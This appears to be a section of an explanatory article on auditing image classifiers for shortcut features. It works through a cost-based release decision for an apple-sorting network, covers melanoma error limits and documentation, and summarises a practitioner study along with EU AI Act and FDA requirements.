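The auditor should first repeat the original test on new pictures, preferably of a different kind from those used in the repair. If the developer retrained on generated pictures of blue trays, the auditor should use photographs of real ones, because the network may have learned to recognise the generator's style. If none of 300 new pictures triggers the error, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

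The auditor should then test related associations, such as green trays, yellow light and the lamp's reflection, both separately and together. It helps to record changes in the scores as well as the answers. When Alavi gave a network eight cues that all pointed to the same answer, changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still supported it. A test based on changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

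The auditor should measure ordinary accuracy for every class and group. *Navigating Shortcuts* warns that the usual tests confirm only that a network avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses the right features. So it is worth repeating the original search on the repaired network, especially when the tools have a low miss rate.

### From a confirmed bug to a decision

Suppose the packing plant has confirmed that the background affects the network's answers. Of the 100,000 apples on its line each day, 5% are bruised and 10% cross a section of blue belt. Rejecting a sound apple costs €0.10, because the plant has to sell it for juice. Missing a bruised apple costs €2, because it spoils others in the box. Sorting by hand, including the staff's own mistakes, costs €2,100 a day more than running the camera, so the network is worth using only if its errors cost less than that.

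The developer retrains the last layer on 100 new photographs from each group. The auditor then tests both versions on 400 other photographs per group.

| Apples | Number a day | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, on grey | 85,500 | 5% | 7% |
| Sound, on blue | 9,500 | 30% | 8% |
| Bruised, on grey | 4,500 | 20% | 10% |
| Bruised, on blue | 500 | 4% | 9% |

The unrepaired network's errors cost about €2,550 a day, so the plant should not release it. Rejecting sound apples on blue is the most obvious fault but accounts for only €285 of this, while missing bruised apples on grey accounts for €1,800. An auditor who tested the shortcut only with sound apples on blue would have overlooked most of the harm.

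After the repair, the errors cost about €1,660 a day. Overall accuracy rises only from 92.0% to 92.8%, which alone would be little reason to prefer the new version. With 400 test photographs, the true error rate for bruised apples on grey could plausibly be as high as 13%, rather than the measured 10%. The errors would then cost about €1,930 a day, which is still below the limit.

The retest also shows that the error rate for sound apples on grey with a reflection from the lamp has risen from 12% to 35%. If 2% of sound apples have such a reflection, the plant will falsely reject about 440 more apples a day, which costs €44. The plant can afford that, but shading the lamp is easier than a second repair. The plant releases the network for this line only, with the lamp shaded and no new belt colours.

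The result depends heavily on how often the feature appears. At a second plant where every belt is blue, the original network's errors would cost €3,250 a day. The developer should estimate how often the feature appears from pictures taken where the network will be used, since the training set may have a very different mix.

A developer can decide whether to release a network that inspects apples by adding up the costs of its errors, but this doesn't work for a network that looks for melanomas. Fewer false alarms can't make up for a missed cancer, so the developer should set a maximum error rate for each group in advance and hold the network back if any group exceeds it. A rare feature can still matter. If 1% of 10,000 melanomas have a plaster beside them, and the plaster raises the network's miss rate on those by 60 percentage points, 60 more patients get the wrong result.

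The record of the decision should let someone else check it later. It should contain:

- the association, the evidence that it causes failures, and any rival explanations that remain
- how often the feature appears in use, and where that estimate comes from
- the repair, the data used for it, and the settings that the developer tried
- results for every group before and after, including those that got worse
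- the tools used in the search and their estimated miss rates
- any restrictions on use, who accepted the remaining risk, and what changes would require a new test

### Does anyone do this?

For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues asked computer vision practitioners in 18 interviews how they would decide whether an image classifier was ready to use. Participants looked at accuracy for each class, browsed the data, and used or wanted attribution maps. They often formed a suspicion from one picture and checked it on others. A few suggested changing the pictures to see how the classifier responded. None used the automatic debugging methods that researchers had developed.

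Balayn and colleagues then built a tool that combined several kinds of explanation and tried it with 18 practitioners. About two thirds identified bugs, but the explanations also misled some people, who settled on the wrong bug because it fitted what they already believed. So practitioners can use such tools when someone provides them, but they still need to test what they find. The study doesn't cover repairs or audits of finished products, and it predates today's vision-language models, so practice may have changed.

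The European Union's AI Act gives some developers a legal reason to look for these faults. It sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices but probably not an apple sorter. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability. It says systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe a method for examining the network's internal features.

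In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical AI products before sale. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that developers test performance in relevant patient groups and explain how they have addressed bias. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't require a particular interpretability method for authorisation.

A developer could follow both sets of rules carefully and still miss the plaster shortcut, because results broken down by age, sex or skin type wouldn't reveal it.
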